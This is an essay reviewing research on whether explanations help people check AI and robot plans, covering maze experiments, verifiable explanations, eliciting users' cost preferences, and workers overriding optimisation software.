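To apply that strategy, a user needs some idea of how often the robot chooses badly, and they learn little about this from ordinary use. Someone who has watched a hundred successful deliveries may conclude that the robot almost never chooses badly, even though they have only seen that its routes reach the destination.

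The cost-benefit account also suggests why explanations failed to reduce overreliance in many earlier experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading the explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task. In one reading test, for example, the explanation of the AI's answer was about as demanding to read as the passage itself. The account predicts that explanations will help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

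### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this on 731 online workers. Each maze had four exits, only one of which was correct, and an "AI" suggested an exit. The researchers had prepared the suggestions and made 80% of them correct, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. When a suggestion was wrong, the path in its explanation went through a wall. Participants first practised with feedback and then worked without it.

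In the first study, 340 people solved mazes of 10 × 10 squares (easy), 25 × 25 (medium) or 50 × 50 (hard). Half of them saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the path highlighted on the maze. In the second study, 170 more people got the path as written directions ("left, left, up, right"). In the third, another 31 people solved hard mazes with explanations that made mistakes more obvious. The highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall for 16 of them, and continued past the wall in blue for the other 15. In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

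The paper's tables give the effects as model coefficients without naming the unit. The coefficients are almost certainly differences in log odds, since one interval extends to 154, which is too large for a difference between two percentages. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong exit compare as follows.

| Comparison | Maze | Ratio of the odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze against easy maze, no explanation | | 53 | 13 to 240 |
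| No explanation against highlighted path | Easy | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| No explanation against highlighted path | Medium | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| No explanation against highlighted path | Hard | 5.7 | 2.4 to 16 |
| Written directions against highlighted path | Medium | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16 |
| Written directions against highlighted path | Hard | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13 |
| No explanation against path that stops at the wall | Hard | 28 | 3.7 to 213 |
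| 1-cent bonus against 50-cent bonus | Hard | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

Without explanations, people accepted wrong exits far more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the path as an explanation clearly helped in hard mazes. It may have helped in medium mazes, but the interval there is also consistent with no effect. In easy mazes, the interval is so wide that highlighting could have cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit to a ninth or raised them fivefold. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore go too far in counting this result as confirmation that explanations make no difference in easy mazes.

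For planning, the most informative comparison is with written directions, which describe exactly the same path as the highlighting. People who got written directions did not do detectably better than people who got no explanation, though they joined the study later, so assignment to the formats wasn't random. To use the directions, they had to trace "left, left, up" square by square across a large grid. People may have the same difficulty with a delivery robot that reports its routes as long lists of turns and numbers.

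The 15 people in the blue-path group were each shown three wrong exits and accepted none of the 45, which is still compatible with a true acceptance rate of about 7%. This shows that people do reject an answer when the mistake is easy to see. But a program can only colour the path blue if it can identify where the path crosses a wall, and a program that can do this could withhold the answer altogether. A robot would likewise need the user's own cost preferences before it could mark a better route for them.

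A better display helped more than a larger bonus did. Raising the bonus fiftyfold, to 50 cents, cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit by a factor of about 2.5. In the same study, highlighting the path cut them by a factor of about 12. But 50 cents is a small bonus, and much larger stakes could have a larger effect.

The fifth study measured how much people valued explanations. Its 76 participants chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only a suggested exit, for 100 credits, and solving it with an explanation as well, for fewer credits. The program adjusted the lower offer until each person had no clear preference between the two. On average, people gave up 17 more credits for highlighting in medium mazes than in easy ones, and 19 more for highlighting than for written directions. Each credit was worth a tenth of a cent or less. The choices fit the theory, since people gave up the most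 credits for the explanations that saved them the most work.

Mazes may be an unusually favourable case for the theory. Before these studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues had preregistered two similar experiments with questions about Wikipedia articles, but stopped both early because the effects looked small. Many participants had skimmed the text for key words, so even the longer texts were probably too easy to make explanations worthwhile. That could plausibly explain the small effects, but the researchers still moved to mazes after the theory had done poorly on another task.

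*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite pattern, in which explanations reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. The explanations in that study listed the features of a case behind the AI's prediction. As the title suggests, such a list is of little use to people who don't know the answer themselves. A path through a maze, by contrast, lets people check an exit they couldn't have found alone, so difficulty by itself doesn't determine whether an explanation helps.

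### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld generalize this, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the sentences that influenced it, which praise the special effects. The review might still end by calling the film terrible, so a person has to read all of it to check the classification. But if the question is where Einstein was born, a person can check the AI's answer by reading one highlighted sentence from a trusted source.

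They compare useful explanations to the certificates that computer scientists use for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding a way to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two linked points match can take an enormous search, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once.

An explanation can therefore describe the AI's reasoning accurately and still not help the user decide whether to accept the plan. For example, the delivery robot's statement that a faster route is "not worth" the extra collisions reflects how the robot weighs time against collisions, but gives the user nothing to check.

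Fok and Weld support their rule with a list of 29 tests of explanations from 25 papers. For each test, they mark whether the explanation let people verify the answer and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

| | Better than either alone | Not better | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not | 0 | 21 | 3 |

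The five successes are the mazes, two kinds of trivia question and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people worked through interactively. In the three ambiguous tests, people and the AI together did better than either alone, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

If the marks for verification had nothing to do with the results, the chance of such a perfect match would be 1 in 118,755, so luck is unlikely to explain it. Hindsight is a more serious worry, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already public. Some of their classifications seem debatable. They mark written reasons as no help with verification in one test on long documents, but interactive reasons as a help in another. That may be right, since people can check more when they can ask follow-up questions,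 but a reader who didn't know the results might have marked them differently. A fairer test would have outsiders classify the explanations before seeing how people performed.

In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, Vasconcelos says developers have few techniques that make checking an answer much easier than doing the task, and suggests that "maybe we need to build some."

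### Which exit is nearest?

In the maze studies, a valid path proved the AI right. An invalid path didn't prove it wrong because, as Fok and Weld note, there could still be a valid path to the same exit. When a robot claims that its route is the cheapest, showing that the route is valid doesn't prove the claim, but finding a cheaper route refutes it.

Fok and Weld discuss a maze task that is much closer to the planning problem. The task is to find which of three exits has the shortest path from the start, and the AI names one. They conjecture that people using the AI will do better than either the person or the AI alone if they are shown the shortest path to each exit, but not if they are shown only the path to the exit the AI named, because seeing that one path barely reduces the work of checking.

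Suppose the AI recommends the left exit and draws a path of 12 steps. The person can count the steps and confirm that the path is valid, but can't tell from it whether either of the other two exits is closer. If the AI also draws paths of 15 steps to the middle exit and 9 to the right one, the person can see at once that the recommendation is wrong.

Nobody appears to have run exactly this experiment. The closest is in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), which gave 264 people networks of points with a cost on each link and asked them to find the shortest path. Each participant saw an AI's suggestion with a full explanation, a partial one or none. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and fewest with a full one. Explanations can therefore help people judge whether a path is the shortest, as well as whether it is valid. But the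 groups differed in how much of the explanation they saw, whereas the conjecture is about whether people see the paths to the rival answers.

The delivery robot's explanations fall between Fok and Weld's two cases. The user sees alternatives to the proposed route, and the robot experiment suggests that this helps a lot. But unlike the three exits, which cover every possible answer, the robot's alternatives are only a selection and can leave out the best route, as with Route D.

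Even three drawn paths prove which exit is nearest only if each is the shortest path to its exit. Suppose the AI misses a shortcut and draws a 14-step path to the nearest exit instead of the 9-step one. The person will compare 12, 15 and 14 steps and reasonably accept the wrong exit. With all three paths drawn, the person no longer has to trust the AI's choice between exits, but still has to trust the search or have a program check a certificate for each exit. A convex coverage set would likewise remove the need to trust a delivery robot's choice between routes, because it includes a best route for every possible set of prices.

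### Rules that allow a loss

On the cost-benefit account, people wrongly say "yes" to save effort. People also seem to lean toward "yes" when no AI has recommended anything. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge whether a set of rules would guarantee a win in a game of capture the flag. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time, such as "always stay off these squares" or "reach the flag before step 20". Engineers use such languages to specify how a robot should behave.

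The game took place on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the red players, who never moved. Participants saw the starting position and a set of rules, and chose one of three answers:

- the rules are valid, so every plan that follows them wins
- the rules are invalid because no plan can follow all of them
- the rules are invalid because some plan follows them and still lets blue lose

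Each person judged 30 cases and earned $0.67 for every correct answer, with an extra $25 for the best score. Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored about 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the rule sets were valid.

Accuracy depended heavily on whether the rules were valid. When they were, people were right more often than wrong (d = 0.82, a large effect). When the rules allowed a loss, people were wrong more often than right, by an even larger margin (d = −1.12). Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. For anyone checking a robot, this bias is worse than the opposite one, because the cases people miss are those in which the robot can fail.

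Clearer presentation didn't solve the problem. Siu and colleagues presented rules as formulas, indented English or decision trees, and detected no difference in accuracy between the formats. Participants preferred the English version, which is another reason not to judge explanations by their ratings. The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from English, but unfamiliar symbols were clearly not the only difficulty. This matters because researchers often praise formal rules as easy to interpret. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that made such claims, and none had tested them on people.

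Participants were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The difference was statistically significant but tiny (d = 0.09). If average confidence follows a bell curve, one person's average on correct answers would be higher than another person's average on wrong answers only about 53% of the time. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident whether they were right or wrong, although participants more familiar with the subject were somewhat more accurate. The results of the delivery-robot experiment were similar.

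### How the game differs from judging a cost

"Every plan that follows these rules wins" and "every other route costs at least as much" are both claims about all plans, so finding one winning plan doesn't prove the first, just as finding one costlier route doesn't prove the second.

The tasks differ in other ways. A participant in the game had to understand a set of logical rules and imagine the plans they allow, while a user of the delivery robot sees one finished route. A losing plan is bad regardless of the alternatives, but to tell whether another route is cheaper, the user has to work out both totals. Personal cost preferences also play no part in the game, because whether blue loses doesn't depend on who is judging. The 45% therefore can't be used to estimate how often people would misjudge a route. The tendency to answer "yes" is more likely to carry over, because it also appeared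 in the robot experiment.

Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped as soon as they found one plan that won. They also cite older research in which people took longer to process negative statements than positive ones. They found signs of the same bias when they reanalysed another group's experiment, in which people trained in temporal logic judged whether a single sequence of events obeyed a formula.

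### Agreement or an unfinished search

People can also lean toward accepting plans because they stop searching too early. Suppose a user checks three detours, and when the robot's route is misaligned, each detour has a one in five chance of being better for them. The user will find nothing better 51% of the time and accept the misaligned route. All of their mistakes are wrong acceptances, because no detour is better than an aligned route.

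An unfinished search can't explain all of people's errors, though. In the robot experiment, the typical participant without explanations rejected 32% of aligned plans, which the user with three detours would never do. In the game, people rejected some valid rules too.

Varying the question in the robot experiment could help separate the causes. Researchers could ask one group "Is this the best route?" and another "Is there a better route?" People who stop searching too early would accept the robot's route under both wordings, answering "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. People who tend to say "yes" would reject more plans under the second wording. To find out whether trust in the robot matters, the researchers could tell everyone that half of the routes are optimal, and tell some participants that the route came from a stranger. If participants accepted fewer of the stranger's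 routes, trust would be part of the cause.

Knowing why people accept these plans would affect design. Rewording the question is easy, but it won't help people who don't search far enough. They need to be shown better alternatives on the screen.

### Making people think first

Some designers use cognitive forcing functions, features that push people to think before they accept an AI's answer. For example, people may have to wait for the AI's advice or make their own decision before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants overrelied on the AI less with these designs than with simple explanations, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited more.

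Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the designs also made people less willing to accept correct advice, and that participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its interface by customer ratings would therefore probably drop the features that worked.

A user who sketches a route before seeing the robot's has an alternative that wasn't chosen using the robot's cost settings. If they don't mind the robot passing a few obstacles to save time, they might draw Route D, which the robot leaves out. In a large building, however, most people's sketches will be worse than a competent planner's route, so they won't show whether the robot's choice is best for the user. Sketching also takes time on every delivery, even when the robot is right.

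Another way to make people think is to give them only part of an explanation and leave them some of the work. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that partial explanations reduced overreliance in the shortest-path task and in a second study where 210 people corrected spelling and grammar, but full explanations reduced it more. This suggests that, at least for path problems, making the check easier works better than making people work harder, as the maze studies also found.

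Other remedies are only proposals. Nobody seems to have tested simply prompting users to look for a better plan before accepting the robot's. Siu and colleagues suggest showing several sets of rules and asking which one is valid, so that people can't just answer "yes". Similarly, a delivery robot could show Route A among its alternatives, without marking which one it chose, and ask the user to pick the route that best fits their cost preferences. Fok and Weld describe a related approach in which the AI gives evidence for and against several options and recommends none. Withholding the recommendation should remove any bias toward the robot's choice, but it can't help users find a better route that isn't listed.

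Training might help if it teaches people to look for failures. Siu and colleagues point out that courses in formal methods give little practice in checking rules by hand, and suggest borrowing from the training of auditors and quality inspectors, though they haven't tested this. In an earlier study they cite, years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than the type of training did, so a short course may not be enough. In their own study, even the participants who knew the subject best were sure of their wrong answers.

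Every remedy that makes people think takes time, and Fok and Weld list slower decisions, more effort and lower satisfaction as the usual drawbacks. The earlier numbers give a rough idea of how much a delay must help. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, a compulsory one-minute wait costs 50 cents per plan. With one plan in ten misaligned and $20 lost on each, the wait pays for itself only if it raises the share of bad plans the user catches by at least 25 percentage points, and by more if it also leads them to reject good ones. That is a large improvement to expect from a pause. Seeing alternatives raised the share by about 31 points in the robot experiment, though reading them also takes time.

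Some people don't have time to check a plan. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had no time to read explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. A busy user might likewise prefer to know how often the robot chooses the best plan, instead of checking each one. But a robot that is right 95% of the time for one user may be right much less often for another, so its accuracy would have to be measured using this user's own cost preferences.

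## When the stated costs are not the user's real costs

A user who knows that a collision costs them $50 and entering a private area costs them $20 could type those prices into the robot. The planner would then look for the best route under those prices, and the user would only need to check its search.

This objection to having users check plans applies well to the delivery-robot experiment, because a planner given a participant's assigned price list would have found the best route every time. The task only makes sense as a stand-in for a harder one, in which the user has preferences but no price list.

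Sukkerd and colleagues expected misalignment because preferences change and robots learn them imperfectly. Changing preferences alone don't answer the objection, because someone who stops caring about private areas at midnight can set that cost to zero, unless they forget or the robot's owner doesn't let them. Imperfect learning is a better answer, but it applies mainly to people who can't state their costs, since a robot doesn't need to learn a cost that its user can type in. So the case for checking plans depends on there being people who can recognise a better route but can't say how much each cost matters to them.

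Such people could well exist, because comparing two routes takes less knowledge than writing a price list. Route B saves 60 seconds over Route A but adds 0.1 expected collisions and 6 private areas. At $1 a second and $50 a collision, Route B is better only for someone who prices a private area below about $9.17. Our user, whose price is $20, can reject Route B knowing only that their price is more than about $9. Route D also saves 60 seconds but adds 0.6 expected collisions, so the user prefers it to Route A if a collision costs them less than $100. A price list can also contain errors without changing the chosen route, but the person filling it in can't see which errors matter, as they could when comparing two routes.

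### What is a tenth of a collision worth?

Suppose the robot asks what you would pay to avoid 0.1 expected collisions. You first need to know what kind of collision it means, because brushing a chair leg costs almost nothing and knocking someone over could cost thousands of dollars. Then you need to picture the average as something concrete, such as one collision in every ten deliveries. If you would pay $20 to prevent a collision that was sure to happen, avoiding 0.1 expected collisions is worth $2 to you. Many people might say $5 instead because $2 sounds careless, and the planner would then use $50 as the cost of a whole collision.

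A user's answer can also depend on when the robot asks. *A survey on preferences of quality attributes in the decision-making*, which covers software that adapts while it runs, says that identifying preferences correctly is a major difficulty and that preferences set at design time may not apply to the conditions the software meets in use. In *ARRoW*, Bencomo, Garcia Paucar and Yuen propose having the program reassess unsuitable weights as evidence comes in. That could correct a bad weight, but the robot's weights would then change without the user's involvement.

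Some people may have no cost preference until they have to choose. Someone who has never thought about a robot passing their colleagues' desks might decide how much it bothers them only after seeing Route B on a map. Decision researchers call such preferences constructed. They make checking harder to define, because the alternatives on the screen help create the standard by which the user judges the plan. A user who first sees a route through ten private offices might then regard four as modest. The robot's statement that a faster route is "not worth" the intrusion could also influence that standard.

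### Comparing objectives in pairs

A designer can ask which of two objectives matters more, and by how much, instead of asking for prices. *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems* (Wohlrab and Garlan, 2021) builds on a standard technique of this kind, the Analytic Hierarchy Process. Each answer is a phrase that stands for a number: "equally preferred" is 1, "moderately" is 3, "strongly" is 5, "very strongly" is 7, and "extremely" is 9.

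In the robot example, someone very strongly prefers safety to speed, extremely prefers safety to saving energy, and has no preference between speed and saving energy. These answers go into a table, with each reverse comparison written as a fraction.

| | Safety | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Speed | 1/7 | 1 | 1 |
| Energy | 1/9 | 1 | 1 |

Wohlrab and Garlan calculate the weights from the table's principal eigenvector. With three objectives, you can get the same weights by multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root, which gives 3.98, 0.52 and 0.48, and dividing each by their total. The weights are about 0.8 for safety and 0.1 each for speed and energy.

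The answers are slightly inconsistent. If safety counts 7 times as much as speed, and speed counts the same as energy, safety should count 7 times as much as energy, but the person said 9. The method compares this inconsistency with what random answers would produce. This table scores 0.01, well below the usual limit of 0.10. A person whose answers score above the limit has to revise them.

Passing this test means only that the answers fit together. They can still be a poor guide to what the person wants, as the next step shows. The example defines a mission's score as

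U = 0.8 × collisions + 0.1 × duration + 0.1 × energy

with collisions as an expected number, duration in timesteps and energy in watt-hours. All three are amounts to keep low, so the planner should prefer a small U. One collision then counts as much as 8 timesteps. If a timestep is a second, the robot will accept an extra collision to save 9 seconds, although its user asked for safety above everything else. Our user, who never claimed to care much about collisions, would want at least 50 seconds.

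### One set of answers, two different routes

"Safety matters seven times as much as speed" has no units, so the planner can't use it until someone decides how much safety to compare with how much speed. Suppose the only routes are A (300 seconds, 0.2 expected collisions) and D (240 seconds, 0.8 expected collisions), and both use the same energy. Route D saves 60 seconds but adds 0.6 expected collisions, so a planner will choose it whenever it treats one collision as equivalent to less than 100 seconds of travel time. With the weights fixed at 0.8 and 0.1, the choice depends on the scales used for collisions and time.

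| How the planner measures collisions and time | Seconds it trades for one collision | Route it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of collisions, and seconds | 8 | D |
| Number of collisions, and minutes | 480 | A |
| Each from 0 to 1, between the better and worse of the two routes | 800 | A |
| Each from 0 to 1, with collisions running from 0 to 10 and time from 240 to 300 seconds | 48 | D |

Wohlrab and Garlan say the method is at an early stage and that designers still need a way to find out which values people consider good enough or insufficient. In later slides, Garlan converts each objective into its own score before applying the weights. This removes the units, but someone still has to choose the ends of each scale, and the last two rows of the table show how much that choice matters.

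The weights would mean the same thing on every scale only if the person's answers changed with the range. Suppose someone would accept 50 seconds of extra travel to avoid one collision, and travel times vary by 60 seconds across the routes. In a building where the routes run from 0.2 to 0.8 collisions, the collision range is worth 30 seconds to them, so they should call safety half as important as speed. In a building where collisions run from 0 to 10, the range is worth 500 seconds, so they should call safety about eight times as important. A person who answers from a general feeling that safety matters will say much the same in both buildings, and the planner will convert their answers into numbers of seconds per collision that differ by a factor of almost 17.

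A better question would name the amounts: "Would you rather cut collisions from 0.8 to 0.2, or travel time from 300 seconds to 240?" The swing-weight method, which Wohlrab and Garlan mention as an earlier approach used for security requirements, uses questions like this. They prefer pairwise comparison because it records finer differences in importance, but I expect leaving out the amounts to cause far larger errors than using a coarse scale would.

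### When several people share one robot

A robot that serves a whole office needs one set of cost weights for people who disagree. In Wohlrab and Garlan's method, each person fills in their own table, and a program checks how closely the resulting rankings agree. If the rankings differ too much, people explain their reasons anonymously and revise their answers over several rounds. The robot then uses an average of everyone's weights, in which some people can count more than others.

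The agreement check uses only the order in which people rank the objectives. Someone who weights safety slightly more than speed and someone who weights it nine times as much count as agreeing completely, although they may want different routes.

The final weights can also differ from what anyone wants. The negotiation tool in Garlan's slides suggests that an end user could reach agreement by moving a slider so that speed outweighs safety by less, or by persuading the safety expert to give way. Wohlrab and Garlan worry that people may instead exaggerate their preferences to cancel out their opponents'.

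Suppose our user, who prices a private area at $20, shares the robot with the colleague who prices it at $5, and they settle on $12.50. At the shared prices, Route A costs $360 and Route B costs $380, so if these are the only routes, the robot proposes Route A. Route A is best under the agreed prices but not for the colleague, who would save $25 with Route B at their own prices. An explanation should state whose prices the robot used.

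### Can people learn what an agent values?

A user could also compare the robot's costs with their own instead of comparing routes. If the two sets of costs have the same ratios, and the robot's search is correct, its plan is optimal for the user. If the ratios differ, the plan may still be optimal, so this check can show that a plan is optimal but can't show that it isn't. The check works only if the user can understand the robot's costs.

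In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested a related ability in 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched a program play a simple strategy game. The program gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted which of four targets it would attack, then saw what it did. One group saw only the move and the score. A second group also saw bars showing the program's forecast of future points of each type for each possible attack. Instead of bars, a third group saw maps highlighting the parts of the game that most affected those forecasts. A fourth group saw both.

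At the end, participants described how the program made decisions, and the researchers graded their descriptions. People who had seen the bars scored higher than people who hadn't (p = 0.012). The evidence that the maps raised scores was weaker (p = 0.086). The group with both explanations scored higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005).

Prediction accuracy depended mostly on the situation, and no group improved with practice. When the program made a counter-intuitive choice between similar enemies, all four groups did no better than random guessing. At three other decision points, people with both explanations were the least accurate and people with neither were the most accurate. Some participants with both explanations complained of having too much to take in. Their group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

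So people can learn roughly what a program values and still be unable to work out what it will do.

The bars helped some people find a flaw in the program, which had learned to expect penalties for attacking its allies even when it was attacking enemies. Only eight participants noticed, and all eight had seen the bars. Roughly seven in eight of the people who saw the bars missed the flaw, even with the relevant numbers on the screen.

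A delivery robot could use similar bars to show the cost it assigns to each objective. The user could divide Route A's $100 bar for collisions by 0.2 to get the robot's price of $500 per collision, then compare that with their own price of $50.

Whether to show weights or behaviour probably depends on the task. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, predict that people will learn more from weights in simple settings and more from examples of behaviour in complex ones. They point out that even someone who understands every weight may be unable to turn them into an optimal plan. Their paper proposes an experiment to test the prediction, with four measures of understanding:

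- describing in their own words what the robot considers and how much each factor matters
- picking the robot's objectives from a list and giving them weights
- choosing the best of several courses of action by the robot's standards
- demonstrating the best course of action themselves

The demonstration earns partial credit. The score is 1 − (R* − R)/R*, where R* is the reward of the best possible course of action and R is the reward of the one the person demonstrates. Someone who earns 95% of the possible reward scores 0.95, whereas a yes-or-no question about the best plan would count a near miss as wrong. An explanation could easily help on one of these measures and not on another, as Anderson and colleagues found with descriptions and predictions.

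Explanations can also help the robot learn. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm names the features its learned reward leaves uncertain, then asks a person to demonstrate what they want. The researchers compare this with asking for a demonstration without context and with first showing the person what the robot would do. They score each method by how well the robot performs after learning from the demonstrations. Improving later performance is a sensible goal for a user who can't put numbers on their preferences, because correcting the robot once could save them from checking every later plan.

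### Workers who override the plan

Even accurate stated costs don't help if the planner's model leaves out an important fact or another cost. People who carry out optimised plans at work often know things that are missing from the software, and field studies show what happens when they change the plan.

Alibaba's packing software selects a box for each order and gives workers instructions for filling it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. In about three-quarters of these cases, workers used a larger box, according to Imdahl's slides summarising the study. Sun and colleagues distinguish two types of deviation. In an information deviation, the worker knows something that leads to a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the worker is unwilling or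 unable to follow the instructions exactly, or simply uses their discretion.

The second category mixes errors with preferences. A worker who wrongly thinks the items won't fit has made an error. But if the worker could make them fit only by spending several minutes rearranging them, the worker is counting a cost that is missing from the software's objective, which is mainly to fill boxes efficiently.

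Sun and colleagues then built software that predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and adjusts its instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised experiment, workers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of the targeted packages, down from 29.5%, and average packing time for those packages fell by 4.5%. The plan that used space less tightly was therefore quicker to carry out, so the original instructions could have been optimal for space without being optimal for the warehouse as a whole.

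Shop managers' costs can also differ from those the software minimises. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* examined 19,417 combinations of items and stores in a supermarket chain and found that managers consistently changed automated orders. It gives two possible reasons: managers' incentives may differ from the costs the system minimises, or managers may think the system performs poorly. We can't distinguish these reasons just from how often managers change orders.

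### Changing the answer or correcting the facts

Two experiments with sellers of car parts suggest that it matters which part of the process people can change. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, merchants could override the decisions of a data-driven tool, and their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides raised profitability for products in the growth stage but lowered it for mature or declining ones. A plausible reason is that past sales are less informative about a growing product, so the merchants' own knowledge adds more.

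In the other experiment, merchants changed a forecast before an inventory algorithm used it. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) found that this raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with automation alone. The merchants contributed what they knew about demand, and the algorithm still did the optimising.

The two results fit the idea that knowing a fact is different from being able to solve a problem with it. A merchant may know that a garage is about to close but still be bad at calculating how many parts to order. The tools and circumstances differed, though, so the results don't prove that correcting inputs is always better than overriding outputs.

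The same applies to the delivery robot. Suppose painters are blocking a corridor on Route A, which adds 100 seconds, and the user knows about the delay but the robot has no data on it. If Routes A and B are the only choices, Route A costs the user $490 and Route B costs $455, so the user is right to reject Route A. If the user enters the delay, Route A costs $540 at the robot's prices and Route B costs $490, so the robot switches to Route B.

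Replanning with the new fact also helps diagnose the disagreement. If the planner switches to the user's choice, the missing fact explains the difference. If it keeps its original plan, the user may have misjudged the alternatives or may be counting a cost that is still missing from the model, which they can then try adding.

### Drivers who choose their own order

Delivery drivers change plans much more often than packers do. *Learning from route plan deviations in last mile delivery*, in Supply Chain Management Review, reports that three out of four deliveries at a large soft-drinks company didn't follow the planned sequence over a year. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 5.8% for packing, because a driver who moves one stop can put several others out of order. Companies often can't include customers' time windows or patterns of congestion in their plans, so some of these changes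 may be improvements. But Li and Phillips, who studied the company's routes, found that drivers were more likely to deviate and lengthen the route when they had more customers to visit. A good order is hardest to find by hand on these routes, because the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of stops.

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, examined 1.4 million parcel deliveries in Shanghai over six months. They predicted travel times between stops, calculated the fastest route and compared it with the route each courier chose. The couriers' routes were predicted to take 91% longer than the fastest ones on average (median 54%). Couriers tended to go to the stop nearest by distance, even when another choice would have saved time later. They did this more in rush hour and when they had more parcels left. Inexperienced couriers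 lost more time.

People seem to have misjudged an optimisation problem here, since the simple rule of going to the nearest stop can leave distant stops for a long trip at the end. The researchers also checked whether couriers had knowledge of traffic that was missing from the model. If so, actual travel times should have been shorter than predicted, but they were longer by a median of 51%.

That is weaker evidence against the couriers than it seems. The predicted travel times could have been too low for every route, including the supposedly optimal one. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul also don't know what navigation tools the couriers had, so many may never have seen a recommended route to reject. And the calculation minimises only travel time, but a courier can do a better job on a longer route by waiting until an office opens or avoiding a failed delivery that would mean returning the next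 day. The study shows that couriers don't minimise predicted travel time, but how much of the difference is a mistake depends on costs the study doesn't measure.

Other evidence on overrides is just as mixed. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul's review finds that departing from an algorithm's advice usually worsens performance, but it includes a field experiment by Kawaguchi in which vending machine stockers often ignored the advice and did no worse. The effect also varies between people. In bail decisions, which involve prediction instead of planning, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* finds that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, and the other 10% do better.

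A company that reacts by banning overrides would lose the good ones along with the bad. Amazon faced this choice in 2026, when warehouse managers ignored software that recommended staffing levels. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, the company concluded that the software couldn't deliver the expected benefits unless managers followed it. Managers complained that the software lacked context. Shopifreaks' newsletter item *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* gives the example of a recommendation to cut staff after a brief slowdown in packages. It also quotes an Amazon planning document that describes enforcement as "our highest-leverage mechanism." If the managers are right, enforcement will make the software's mistakes harder to correct. Letting managers enter what they know about the warehouse floor would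 be a better first step.

### What an accuracy score measures

Participants in the delivery-robot experiment didn't have to work out their own prices or notice whether the map was missing anything, so their accuracy scores may be higher than real users would achieve. Suppose the prices a person has in mind lead to the wrong verdict on one plan in five, and that these errors are unrelated to their mistakes in applying the prices. The typical participant's accuracy with explanations would fall from 82% to 69%, because 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.2 is about 0.69. Without explanations, it would fall from 56% to 54%. The benefit of explanations would shrink from about 26 percentage points to about 16. The one-in-five figure is invented, but any such error rate below one in two would shrink the benefit without eliminating it.

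Explanations might also help real users decide how much privacy matters to them, for example by showing that a route saves 60 seconds by crossing six more private areas. The experiment couldn't measure this benefit because its participants were assigned their cost preferences.

The scoring also treats the researchers' map as complete. A user who rejected Route A because of the painters would have been marked wrong, even though that was the right decision. In a real building, a tool that persuaded such users to accept Route A would raise their scores but slow their deliveries.

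Researchers could test how well people check plans for themselves by having them choose between real routes, live with the results, and face the same choices again a week later without seeing the robot's recommendation. If people choose consistently, researchers could use those choices to judge whether they were right to accept the robot's plan. People who choose differently each time may have no settled preference, in which case whether the plan is best for them has no fixed answer.

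## When a language model writes the plan or the explanation

In the delivery-robot examples so far, a program calculated every figure from a map. The user may disagree with how much weight the robot gives each factor, but Route B does take 240 seconds. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can write a plan or an explanation without calculating anything. Someone could ask it for "a quick route that doesn't disturb people too much" and get a route and a reason for choosing it.

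The language model may have written that route without using any set of costs. If asked for its costs, it may only give three plausible numbers that played no part in the choice, and its next route may fit a different set. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, note that the output of language models can vary even when the prompt stays the same. The way the model writes a route doesn't guarantee that the route has the lowest cost or that the robot can follow it.

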